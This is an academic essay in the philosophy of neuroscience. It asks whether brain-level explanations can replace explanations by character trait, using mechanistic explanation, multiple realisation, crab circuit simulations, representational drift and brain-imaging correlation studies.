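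Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected to Craver's test on the grounds that nobody can change a whole independently of its parts, much the same objection Baumgartner had raised to interventions on traits. In response, Craver, Glennan and Povich revised the test in their 2021 paper *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. In the new version, a researcher insults the man and records the part to see whether the insult affects it. She then changes the part to see whether he still lashes out. Together, the two experiments can show that the part lies on the causal path between the insult and the outburst.

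In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the revised test keeps the spirit of the original, which aimed to explain what it is to be a component without treating it as a kind of causation. They have a point, since the revised test relies on causal paths. But a neuroscientist can still use the revised test to find out what in the man produces his outbursts.

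### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr used "level" in a different sense, to distinguish three questions about any system that processes information. His book *Vision* (1982) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, we ask what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits our idea of a fair bill, in which the order of the goods doesn't affect the total and buying nothing costs nothing. At the algorithmic level, we ask how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding the units first and carrying. At the implementation level, we ask what physically carries out those steps, such as metal wheels or transistors.

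Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same machine, whereas Craver's levels contain different things, one inside another. A wheel in the register is at a lower level than the register in Craver's sense, but Marr's three questions apply to both. "The neural level" can therefore mean either the physical description of the whole man or a description of some small part of him.

For the murderer, the answer to the computational question might be that he keeps his standing from falling, as long as he can tolerate the consequences. At least two algorithms would do this. He might imagine how he would look after each possible response and choose the least shameful, or he might repeat whatever ended his last embarrassment. These would lead him to act differently in an unfamiliar situation, so a psychologist could try to tell them apart without examining his brain. Marr thought scientists could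 study what a system computes largely without knowing how its hardware works. Piccinini thinks evidence about neurons should also count for or against a proposed computation.

### A sketch of the murderer's mechanism

A mechanistic explanation of how the man avoids humiliation might have four steps. He detects a threat to his standing, judges how bad it is, selects a response and suppresses the others. Neuroscientists understand some of these steps better than others.

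The body responds to such threats. Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny (2004) reviewed 208 laboratory studies of stress and found that people released the most cortisol, a stress hormone, when others could judge them and they could not control the outcome. But the man's cortisol rises after he has taken a remark as a threat, so it doesn't explain why he took it that way. The phrase "detects a threat to his standing" is a placeholder for whatever enables his brain to treat a quiet hint about his past as more dangerous than a shouted insult.

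Some evidence about how the brain values outcomes comes from Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008), who found that the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, responded both when people won money and when they read that strangers thought well of them. This finding is as relevant to the benefactor as to the murderer. A small group of cells that release dopamine also affects movement, feeling and attention. In *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology*, Timothy Schroeder (2016) says that philosophers disagree about how to interpret the activity of these cells. Some interpret it as pleasure, others as a change in how well one's desires seem to be satisfied, and others as a judgement about what is best to do. We still have no explanation of why this man's brain gives so much weight to ridicule.

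Selection has much better support, at least for simple movements. Schroeder describes three influences that meet deep in the brain. They come from neurons already primed to cause particular movements, regions concerned with perception and thought, and the dopamine cells. Together they release some of the primed movements and keep holding back the rest. This could explain how the man's arm came down once he was ready to strike. It doesn't yet explain how he came to use violence when he might have left town, since leaving town is not a movement that neurons can be primed to cause.

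The same system provides part of the restraint, and the schoolteacher's tumour suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex also contributes. But holding back a movement for a fraction of a second may work quite differently from keeping one's temper through a long dinner.

The explanation is thus most complete near the muscles and least complete where the man has to understand what was said. The first two steps make his trait a dread of humiliation rather than of poverty or pain, so the biggest gaps are in the part of the mechanism that distinguishes this trait from others.

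### Is a psychological explanation an unfinished one?

Craver calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a sketch. In a sketch, words such as "regulate" or "process" often stand in for parts and activities that scientists have yet to describe, as "detects" does in the four steps above. Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that psychologists' explanations are sketches.

They had in mind functional analysis, which the philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1983. A psychologist who uses it explains a person's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the same person, without mentioning the person's parts. For example, a child can do long division because she can copy numbers, multiply and subtract in the right order. Piccinini and Craver hold that such an analysis leaves out structural details of a mechanism, and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies them.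 Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates the claims that functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that functional explanations are a type of mechanistic explanation, and that functional explanations are unsatisfactory until completed. One could accept the first two claims and reject the third.

Craver wants an explanation to identify parts because a diagram of boxes and arrows may only redescribe what a person does, or show one way someone *could* do it. The four steps might be plausible but false of this man.

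In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020), Daniel Weiskopf answers that whether a model shows how something actually works depends on the evidence for the model. Psychologists can collect such evidence without naming parts, for instance by testing separately whether the child can multiply. Shapiro makes a similar case in *Mechanism or Bust* (2017). One of his examples, recounted in Rumana's *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025), is an experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to answer when the number had been on the list as when it hadn't. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would usually have been faster when there was one. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. That explains the equal times, and it is hard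 to see what naming the neurons would add.

Weiskopf goes further and argues that a good psychological model may have components that match no part of the brain. In John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories, a new item activates memories of similar ones, and "attentional gates" make some features count for more than others. The memories are probably spread over much of the cortex, and the gates may have no specific location. Weiskopf points out that the gates still meet Craver's own conditions for a real part. They have stable properties, show up in several kinds of test, respond to manipulation and belong to normal functioning. He denies that ALCOVE is a sketch of a mechanism, because adding detail would make it a finer model of memory and attention, not an anatomical one.

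A psychologist could build a similar model of the murderer. It might compare each remark with humiliations he remembers, giving more weight to those witnessed by people he admires. If the model predicted which remarks would enrage him and how his reaction would change with a different audience, she would have explained a good deal about him without referring to neurons.

Another of Weiskopf's examples supports his case less well. John Hummel and Irving Biederman designed a model that recognises objects from simple shapes such as blocks and cones. Cells in the model have to fire in step, and they do so through links that work at infinite speed, which Hummel and Biederman admitted is incorrect. Weiskopf regards the links as a useful fiction, because distant groups of neurons do synchronise somehow. But a mechanist would want to know how they do it, and the model doesn't explain that, so in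 this case it seems fair to call it incomplete.

Some mechanists, such as Stuart Glennan, would count widely distributed activity as a part, which would make ALCOVE mechanistic after all. Weiskopf objects that the word "mechanism" would then mean very little, since mechanists usually insist that the location and timing of parts matter. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* makes a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver infer what functional analyses are from what they *should* be.

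Rumana thinks the answer depends on what one wants to explain. A psychologist explaining a type of behaviour can reasonably leave out parts that vary from person to person. She can also leave them out when answering a narrow question about one act, such as why the man struck the acquaintance rather than walking out. But if she wants to explain the killing as a particular event, everything that made a difference to it is relevant, including his neurons. On this view, "he dreaded humiliation" can be a complete answer to a juror's question and still be only part of an explanation of what happened.

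Rumana also suggests that functional analysis may differ from mechanistic explanation because functional analysis refers to tasks. If what counts as doing a task well depends on the situation, whatever the mechanism inside the person, then no description of the mechanism includes the task. The murderer's task, for example, is to save face, and what counts as saving face depends partly on his friends.

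### Schroeder's causal map

Even someone who thinks psychology need not refer to parts may have to consider neuroscience. Schroeder uses the term "causal map" for a complete account of how individual neurons and small groups of them cause bodily movement. He argues that any theory of motives implies something about what this map will look like, even if its proponents regard neuroscience as irrelevant.

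In one example, Farhad thinks it best to raise his hand and vote for a strike, and he raises it. Some philosophers say the thought alone motivated him, while others say he must also have had a standing desire to do what is best. Farhad will probably remember the thought, and people form such memories only if signals reach the hippocampus. So whatever realises his thought must be able to affect the hippocampus. Desires also have typical causal features. On one common view, satisfying a desire tends to bring pleasure, and desires influence action much as hunger and thirst do. If neuroscientists found that a structure with those features helps to cause every voluntary movement, the first group's view would be hard to defend.

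They might reply that in Farhad's case this structure was part of the thought. Mental categories needn't follow anatomical ones, so this grouping is allowed. But the thought would then have the features these philosophers use to distinguish desires from thoughts, so they would contradict themselves.

Schroeder relies only on generalisations about normal human beings, and doesn't assume that each mental state matches one kind of neural state. He accepts that what some regions respond to varies between people. Part of the fusiform gyrus, for example, responds to cars in car experts and to chess positions in chess players. He also expects the map of the brain's wiring to need interpretation, because it will have labels like "central nucleus of the amygdala", not "the passions". He thinks neuroscientists' broader claims about what such regions do are much less secure than their claims about the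 wiring.

His argument challenges theories more than everyday explanations. The murderer's friends can say that he dreaded humiliation without having a view about how desires differ from thoughts. But a psychologist who claims that he acted from dread *and not* from jealousy has to say what each would typically cause, and neuroscientists might find that whatever made his arm move fits jealousy better.

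### Between reduction and autonomy

*Reductive explanation between psychology and neuroscience* (2020) describes reductionists as appealing only to lower-level entities and their activities. Whether mechanists disagree depends on whether the lower level includes the way the parts are organised. If it does, David Lewis could accept everything Craver says and add that the organised parts are the state that fills the role of the man's dread. Piccinini comes close to this when he describes higher-level properties as aspects of the lower-level properties that realise them. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish Lewis's view from the mechanists'.

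The mechanists' difference from John Bickle's molecular reductionism is easier to test. Suppose researchers found that altering a certain molecule reduced people's dread of ridicule by a predictable amount, whichever circuits it acted in and whoever they were with. Bickle would then have good grounds for saying that the molecule explains the dread. If the same change made one man indifferent to ridicule and another forgetful, researchers would need to refer to the circuits to explain the difference. The experiments on CREB and fear in mice favour the mechanists, because the researchers erased a particular memory only when they killed particular cells.

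A different finding would divide mechanists from those who, like Weiskopf, think psychology is autonomous. Psychological and neural models sometimes describe the causes of behaviour differently, and *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, a post on the Brains blog, leaves open how much they can differ. Suppose a psychologist's model of the murderer has one step that detects a threat and another that judges how much it matters. She can change each separately. When he mishears a remark, he doesn't react, and when he stops caring what these friends think, he hears it correctly and shrugs. Neuroscientists then discover that the same cells do both jobs and that nothing they do to those cells affects one job without affecting the other. Piccinini and Craver would expect her to revise her model, or at least to regard it as a convenient simplification. Weiskopf could say that it already describes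 real causes, because it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes what the man hears or cares about.

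## Whether many neural states can realise one trait

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that different neural states can do the same psychological job. The argument that neural explanations cannot replace explanations by trait starts from this claim. But Putnam's examples were pain and hunger, which people share with octopuses, and octopuses presumably lack traits such as a dread of humiliation. The argument about traits therefore needs evidence that the neural states behind the same trait differ between people, or within one person.

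### Putnam's octopus

In *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967 under another title, Putnam says that anyone who wanted to prove that pain is a brain state would have to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any creatures on other planets that can feel pain would all have to be capable of this state.

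Putnam admitted that pain might be the same brain state in every species that feels it. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately but have almost the same structure, and evolution might have produced matching states for pain in the same way. But according to identity theory, *every* psychological state is a brain state, so one counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, or some other psychological state we share with octopuses, would provide one.

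He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by how it connects what an animal senses with what it does and with its other states. We call an animal thirsty only if it tries to drink and stops when it has had enough. When two animals behave alike, we have some reason to think they are organised alike, but much less reason to think they are physically alike in detail. The same is true of two donors whom we call vain because of how they give. But if we group people by a rough pattern in their conduct, it isn't surprising that different neural states underlie it, and a critic can ask whether those people share a single trait.

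### Fodor's disjunctions

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into an argument about laws. Suppose psychologists establish that people who dread humiliation hide their failures. To reduce this law to neuroscience, in the sense Fodor had in mind, someone would have to establish three others:

1. A person dreads humiliation if and only if his brain is in state N.
2. A person hides his failures if and only if his brain is in state M.
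3. State N brings about state M.

The first two are bridge laws, which connect the terms of one science with those of another. Suppose that three neural states, N1, N2 and N3, can each realise the dread. The best bridge is then "a person dreads humiliation if and only if his brain is in N1 or N2 or N3". Fodor accepts that this statement might be true of everyone, but he denies that it is a law. He thinks laws connect natural kinds, which are the classes a science uses to state its laws, and a mixed list of neural states is unlikely to be a natural kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrate, and another that friction produces heat, but Fodor doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat.

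His main example comes from economics. Gresham's law says, roughly, that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some people pay with strings of wampum, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physicist would need an enormous list of physical descriptions to cover all these events, and a physical law would also have to cover every kind of money that people *could* use.

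Fodor still believed that every psychological event is a physical event, and he thought neuroscientists should explain how each realiser produces its effects. His view also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. Suppose a fourth state, N4, realises the dread but does not lead people to hide their failures. People in N4 are then exceptions to the psychologists' law, though no neural law has failed. The psychologists could remove the exceptions by dividing the dread into four traits, but they would lose their generalisation about people who dread humiliation.

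N1, N2 and N3 may still have something in common. Fodor said the question was empirical, and that in 1974 there were firm data only for the roughest matches between kinds of psychological state and kinds of neural state. That partly reflected how little anyone knew about the brain.

### Species, people and one brain

Differences in how a trait is realised are easiest to find between species. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, human memory depends on the hippocampus, while bee memory depends on structures called mushroom bodies. But all humans might still remember in the same way, so a neuroscientist who studies only people could ignore this difference.

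If one neural state realises the dread of humiliation in everyone who has it, neuroscientists could study that state in volunteers and use what they learned to explain the murderer. If a different state realises it in each person and lasts for life, they could still locate the murderer's dread in his brain, but they would have to study each other person separately. If the state also changes within one brain, his dread at twenty and at forty might have no neural state in common, although he has had the trait throughout.

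Several philosophers have argued that realisers do vary this much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Endicott appealed to the way brains reorganise during development and after injury. Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have several possible realisers in one person even at a single moment, but said that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

### Identities for one kind of creature

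David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 by comparing mental states with winning lottery numbers. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem inconsistent until we add that there is one winning number *per week*, 03 this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in people and another in molluscs.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, develops this into an account of local reduction. For creatures with a certain physical structure, he says, there is a physical state that they are in if and only if they are in pain. He argues that anyone building a creature with a psychology would need such matches, because controlling when the creature was in pain would require giving it a physical state that was both necessary and sufficient for its pain.

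Kim admits that a reduction covering a whole species may be too broad, and that the neural basis of pain could change within one organism, so he allows an individual to have different structures at different times. If the murderer's brain changed enough, we might need one reduction of his dread for March and another for April. It would be odd to call a collection of such reductions a science of the trait.

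John Bickle answers that the realisers of temperature vary this much too, and physicists have still reduced it. The molecules in a sealed flask of gas constantly change position and speed, but the temperature can stay steady because a huge number of arrangements have the same mean kinetic energy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that variation within one brain makes reduction impossible. But to reduce a trait in the same way, neuroscientists would have to find some quantity that stays the same while the cells change, and nobody has yet found one for the dread of humiliation.

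### Jade

Kim also used multiple realisation against psychology. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose you examine a thousand pieces of jade, all green, and then learn that every one was jadeite. You would have good evidence that jadeite is green but little that nephrite is, and so little that jade in general is green. Similarly, if dread of humiliation is N1 in some people and N2 in others, what psychologists learn from people in N1 might not hold for people in N2. Kim concluded that a state with many different realisers is not a proper scientific kind, and that psychologists would do better to study each physical type separately.

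Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that pain is unlike jade, because psychologists already have generalisations that seem to hold however pain is realised, though he could not explain why they do. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes him as perplexed that there are any sciences other than physics. According to Loewer, Fodor and Kim both believed that physical particles and fields constitute or realise everything the other sciences study, but only Fodor believed that some of those sciences have kinds and laws that do not reduce to those of physics.

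Colin Klein gives Kim's worry some support with the example of brittleness. Materials scientists' findings about brittle steel seldom hold for brittle glass. Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, likewise argues that disjunctions are a poor basis for generalisations, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such disjunctions to defend psychology's independence.

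One could test whether a trait is like jade. Psychologists might identify people who dread humiliation by how they behave among friends, then study how some of them react to something new, such as an anonymous insult online. If the rest reacted the same way, that would be evidence that the trait is a real kind. If the result held only for people whose brains were alike in some respect, psychologists would have reason to divide the trait.

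### Whether a general explanation is a better one

Putnam also argued that the more general explanation is the better one. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch fits through a hole one inch square, but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought the peg's size and shape explain this, and that a description of every molecule in it would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

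Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with more detail than people want is still an explanation. Scientists investigating why smoking causes cancer look for the harmful ingredients in the smoke. These ingredients may differ between cigarettes, but they are still relevant to why a particular smoker fell ill.

Sober shows with some simple probability theory what the details can add. We can apply it to the murderer with invented figures. Suppose 80 per cent of people who dread humiliation are in N1 and 20 per cent are in N2. When someone threatens to expose them, 1 per cent of those in N1 attack, and 11 per cent of those in N2. The rate for everyone with the trait is a weighted average:

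0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.03

Someone who knows only that the man has the trait should give him a 3 per cent chance of attacking. If she learns that he is in N2, she should raise it to 11 per cent. The 3 per cent figure would also change in a population with different proportions of N1 and N2, even if the states themselves were the same.

Sober also questions Fodor's ban on disjunctions in laws. The law that water boils above 100 °C looks like a long disjunction, since it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. Someone could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas N1 and N2 may work quite differently. Sober accepts this difference but sees no reason for it to keep disjunctions out of laws.

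Scientists want depth as well as breadth, and Sober thinks there is no objective rule for choosing between them, so he doesn't conclude that lower-level explanations are always better. This weakens the argument that neural explanations cannot replace explanations by trait, because a neural state could explain one man's attack even if a hundred other states could realise the same trait. But on Sober's view, if we replaced the trait explanation, we would learn more about this man and lose an explanation that covers everyone else who dreads humiliation.

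### Fine-grained brains and coarse-grained minds

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisation often seems common because philosophers describe mental states broadly and brain states in detail. For example, philosophers say that a person and an octopus are both hungry because both look for food, but treat any anatomical difference as proof that their brains are in different states. If philosophers described hunger in as much detail as the brain, they would notice that people and octopuses want different foods and look for them differently. If they described the brain as broadly as hunger, they might find that the two species' brains have much in common.

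Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists learned much of what they know about human vision from monkeys, which they could hardly have done if every species saw by different means. Kenneth Aizawa replies that researchers can usefully compare two brains without assuming that they realise vision in the same way. Carrie Figdor adds that brain scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, or when one person does it twice. Neuroscientists use the word "degeneracy" for such cases, where parts with different structures can do the same job.

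The complaint about grain applies easily to traits. "He dreads humiliation" is a coarse description that fits a man who blushes and changes the subject as well as one who kills. If their brains differ, that may be because they have different traits. But we can't assume this in every case, or no evidence could ever show that a trait had two realisers. We need a way to tell which differences matter to whether two people share a trait.

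### Polger and Shapiro's test

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set out conditions for genuine multiple realisation in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things must do the same job by different means, and the differences between them must contribute to doing that job. In their words, the two must be "differently the same". The physical differences must also amount to more than the individual differences that psychologists already recognise between the two. An aluminium corkscrew and a steel one fail the first condition, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and their other differences are irrelevant to the job.

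They use this test to reject a famous ferret experiment as a case of vision with a new realiser. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could still see, but considerably worse than normal ferrets, so the function wasn't quite the same. The tissue that received these signals had also developed some of the anatomy of ordinary visual cortex, so the realiser wasn't entirely different either.

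Suppose two donors give large sums in public. One enjoys praise, and the other can't bear to be overlooked. If the second stops giving once his employer promotes him, and the first never stops, they had different traits that produced similar behaviour for a time. To share one trait realised by different neural states, both would have to give and hold back in the same circumstances, although different processes in their brains led them to do so.

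Polger and Shapiro think multiple realisation is fairly rare by this standard. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a post on the Brains blog, says the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor and his followers assumed. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test may exclude the ability of living things to keep doing a job when their parts change, which biologists care about. Aizawa points to cases in which a change in one part makes up for a change in another, so the result is exactly the same. Biologists have studied one such case in great detail.

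### Twenty million circuits for one rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Three groups of these cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how many different circuits could produce this rhythm. They simulated the circuit with one model cell for each group. They combined several versions of each cell with several strengths for each connection to make about 20 million circuits.

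They then compared the circuits with recordings from real lobsters, checking the order in which the cells fired, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. About a fifth of the circuits produced roughly the right pattern. About 450,000, or 2 per cent of all the circuits, also fell within the range of the real animals on every measure. Many of these differed greatly in the strength of their connections, and their cells also differed in how easily electrical currents passed through them.

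Real crabs vary too, so the variation is not just a peculiarity of the model. David Schulz and colleagues (2006) measured currents in the same identifiable neuron in different crabs and found two- to fourfold differences. The circuits also pass much of Polger and Shapiro's test, because the differences help to explain why the result is the same. In a circuit with one weak connection, for example, a stronger current elsewhere can keep the rhythm normal.

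Different states realise one rhythm in one species when we describe the circuits by their particular strengths. One might still say that this describes a single realiser too finely, because all the circuits have the same three kinds of cell, connected in the same basic layout, and 98 per cent of the combinations failed to match the animals. A biologist interested only in the layout could say that every lobster has the same circuit, but she would need the particular strengths to explain why one lobster's rhythm stays normal when she blocks a certain current.

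It is harder to say whether they realise one *disposition*. Lamont Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the circuits of crabs and found that they all kept up the rhythm across a range of temperatures the animals might meet in the sea. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in different ways in different crabs. The crabs share a disposition if we define it by what they do in ordinary water, but not if we include extreme heat. Similarly, two men who react alike to every insult at work might react very differently after a bereavement, and we would have to decide whether that gave them different traits.

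### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

The crab experiments compare different animals, but other researchers have followed the neurons of a single animal for weeks, which can help show whether realisers change within one brain. Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a cue. The mice performed equally well from week to week, but many of the neurons active at a given point in the maze became inactive or became active at a different point. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift.

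Yaniv Ziv and colleagues (2013) had found something similar in the hippocampus of mice that ran along a familiar track. Any two days had only 15 to 25 per cent of the active cells in common, yet the researchers could still work out where a mouse was from those shared cells. Unnoticed changes in the mice's surroundings or behaviour might have explained the turnover. Jason Climer and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal Representations Drift in Stable Multisensory Environments* (2025) by using virtual reality to control what mice saw and smelled. The set of active cells still drifted, though the most excitable cells drifted less than the others.

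Drift would support the argument about traits if the changing cells had nothing in common that explained the constant behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Rule and colleagues (2020) reanalysed recordings like Driscoll's and found that the drift was far from random. A fixed rule for reading the animal's position from its neurons gradually became less accurate, but modest changes in the connections could have kept it accurate. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys repeating the same reaching movements for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, but once the researchers aligned the recordings mathematically, the overall pattern of activity was much the same. In rats, Kristopher Jensen and colleagues (2022) found that even individual neurons in motor areas stayed stable for weeks while the animals performed a well-learned movement.

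In the motor system, then, a daily list of active cells probably describes a single realiser in too much detail, like a list of molecules' positions where a temperature would do. In the hippocampus, it is less clear what stays the same, because the rule for decoding the cells' activity may itself have to change. Both kinds of study follow a learned task over a few weeks or years. A dread of humiliation may last for decades, and no one has tracked the neurons that realise it, even for a day.

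### Damage in different places

Human evidence comes from people who began to break the law after brain damage, like the schoolteacher with the tumour. In *Lesion Network Localization of Criminal Behavior*, Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases with good evidence that the damage and the crimes were linked in time. No single region was damaged in all the patients.

The researchers then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of each damaged area. All 17 areas were linked to the same network, which includes parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. A second group of 23 patients, for whom the timing was less certain, gave similar results. Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues (2025) later compared the 17 cases with about 700 patients whose brain damage had caused other symptoms. Damage to a bundle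 of fibres connecting the frontal and temporal lobes on the right side had the strongest association with crime.

These results support Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about grain. Criminal behaviour seems to have many neural causes if we list the damaged places, but only one if we describe the network. However, the network is large, and the method estimates each patient's connections from the brains of other people. The method may also exaggerate how much the cases have in common, because damage almost anywhere is likely to have some link with the brain's best-connected regions. This is why the comparison with other patients is important.

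Even if there is a single network, it needn't realise a trait. A car may stop because of a blocked fuel line or a broken spark plug. We can learn something from either fault about what the engine needs to run, but neither shows that the car had a disposition to stop. Similarly, most people seem to need this network to restrain themselves or to understand how their conduct affects others. "Criminal behaviour" also covers very different acts, so some of these patients may have had no motive or trait in common. We therefore can't use the study to work out how many neural states realise the dread of humiliation, but it does show that an observer can mistake damage in several places for several separate causes.

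### Scans of thousands of people

Brain imaging of personality seems to offer a more direct test. Researchers ask many people to complete a questionnaire, scan their brains, and look for a brain feature that correlates with the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the feature and the score match perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

Scott Marek and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals*, used data from about 50,000 people to see how large such correlations usually are. They mainly compared the thickness of the cortex and the connections between brain regions with tests of mental ability and measures of mental health. In their largest carefully cleaned sample, the median correlation was 0.01. The largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences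 between people. Many earlier studies had scanned about 25 people, and in samples of that size correlations vary so much by chance that two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Studies of personality have done no better. Reut Avinun and colleagues (2020) compared brain structure in 1,107 students with their scores on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They found only one weak association, between conscientiousness and the surface area of a region in the temporal lobe, and advised caution about it because earlier studies had not found it.

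Correlations near zero between a trait and single neural features could arise whether the trait has many realisers or one. We would expect them if some vain people had an unusually active striatum and others an unusually quiet one, because the effects would cancel out. But we would also expect them if every vain person had the same *combination* of features. Suppose a trait is the sum of *n* independent, equally important features. Each feature then has a correlation of 1/√*n* with the trait. With 10,000 features, that is 0.01, although the whole set would predict the trait perfectly.

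Researchers can look for combinations by using many features at once. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used the brain connections of 884 young adults to predict their Big Five scores. They could reliably predict only openness, with a correlation of 0.24 between predicted and actual scores, which is stronger than for most single features but still very weak. Their method might have missed the combination, or the scans might not show the details that matter, since each point in a scan averages over a very large number of neurons.

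Unreliable measures also make real correlations look smaller. A measure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result for the same person. The correlation we observe is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two measures. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) found an average reliability of about 0.4 for common measures of brain activity during tasks. If such a measure is compared with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like about 0.17. Leon Ooi and colleagues (2025), in *Longer Scans Boost Prediction and Cut Costs in Brain-Wide Association Studies*, examined 76 measures of people in nine datasets and found that predictions improved with more people and with longer scans.

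But unreliable measures can't be the whole explanation. With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.01 would mean a true one of about 0.02. Researchers can also measure the structure of the cortex quite reliably, and Avinun and colleagues still found almost nothing. So probably no single feature large enough to show up on a scan realises one of the Big Five. That counts against a crude version of the identity theory, on which vanity might be the unusual size of some part of the brain, but not against Lewis or Kim, who never said that the realiser would be simple.

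The questionnaires may also be part of the problem. A neuroticism score combines answers about worry, sadness, anger and embarrassment. Two people can get the same score even if one worries about money and the other about what his friends think of him, so differences between their brains might only reflect differences in what they fear. A better test would start with people who respond alike, over several years and in several settings, when someone threatens to shame them, and would scan each of them many times.

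## Whether one neural state can realise many traits

The second premise of the argument about traits is that one kind of neural state can realise many traits. If this is true, a neuroscientist could know everything about the murderer's neural state and still be unable to tell whether he dreaded humiliation. Fewer philosophers have defended this premise than the first, and read literally, it contradicts a thesis that most of them accept.

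### Physical duplicates

If supervenience is true and the murderer dreads humiliation, then a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, with exactly similar surroundings and an exactly similar past, dreads it too. On the strict reading of the second premise, the duplicate could have a different trait. These claims contradict each other, so non-reductive physicalists, who accept supervenience, can't accept the premise as it stands.

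A dualist might accept that one neural state can realise many traits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, property dualists allow that someone with exactly the same physical properties as a conscious person might have no mental life at all. Philosophers call such creatures zombies. But zombies give the claim little support. If every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, the murderer's zombie duplicate would leave the same jobs and strike the same blow. He would not feel dread, and perhaps he would lack the trait for that reason, but he couldn't have some other trait that would have led him to behave differently. For that, a dualist would also have to deny that physical causes are enough to move the body.

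To keep both the premise and supervenience, one has to weaken the premise. One could hold fixed only part of the brain, only what is inside the skull, or only the brain's activity at one moment. Or one could hold everything fixed and deny that the physical facts leave only one correct description of the man.

### One region, many jobs

Part of the brain can be in much the same state in people who want different things. Keise Izuma and colleagues found that the striatum responds both when people win money and when strangers praise them. So a neuroscientist who saw the benefactor's striatum respond as he signed could not conclude that he wanted praise.

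Neuroscientists often draw conclusions of this kind. They see activity in a region that was active in other studies when people were doing a particular thing, and infer that their own subjects were doing it too. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. It is logically invalid unless the region is active *only* when people are doing that thing. It can still provide evidence, and Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, supports the conclusion that a person is using language.

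He searched a database of 3,222 comparisons from published scanning studies and counted how many reported activity in a 20 mm cube centred on a point in this area.

| | Comparisons involving language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the area | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the area | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons and 8 per cent of the others, so activity was about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved. By the usual convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. If someone initially put the chance that language was involved at 50 per cent, learning that the area was active should raise their estimate to 69 per cent. An initial estimate of 10 per cent should rise to only about 20 per cent.

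Smaller regions did better, with a ratio of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and only 1.7 for a 40 mm one. Poldrack also suggested that a network of regions might be a better guide than any single region. His figures depend on how the database classified studies, and categories like "language" and "memory" are very broad. He also noted that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. For example, giving in public is poor evidence of vanity if many modest people do it too.

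Some researchers thought Poldrack had shown that all reverse inferences fail. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls this too pessimistic, but describes one that did fail. For years, researchers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until others found that effort activates it even without conflict.

These results don't quite show that one neural state can realise several traits, since two regions that look equally active on a scan may be in very different states. But suppose a group of cells in the amygdala fires in exactly the same way in two men, in response to signals about ridicule in one and signals about danger to his children in the other. The same local state then belongs to two different dispositions, because the cells have different connections.

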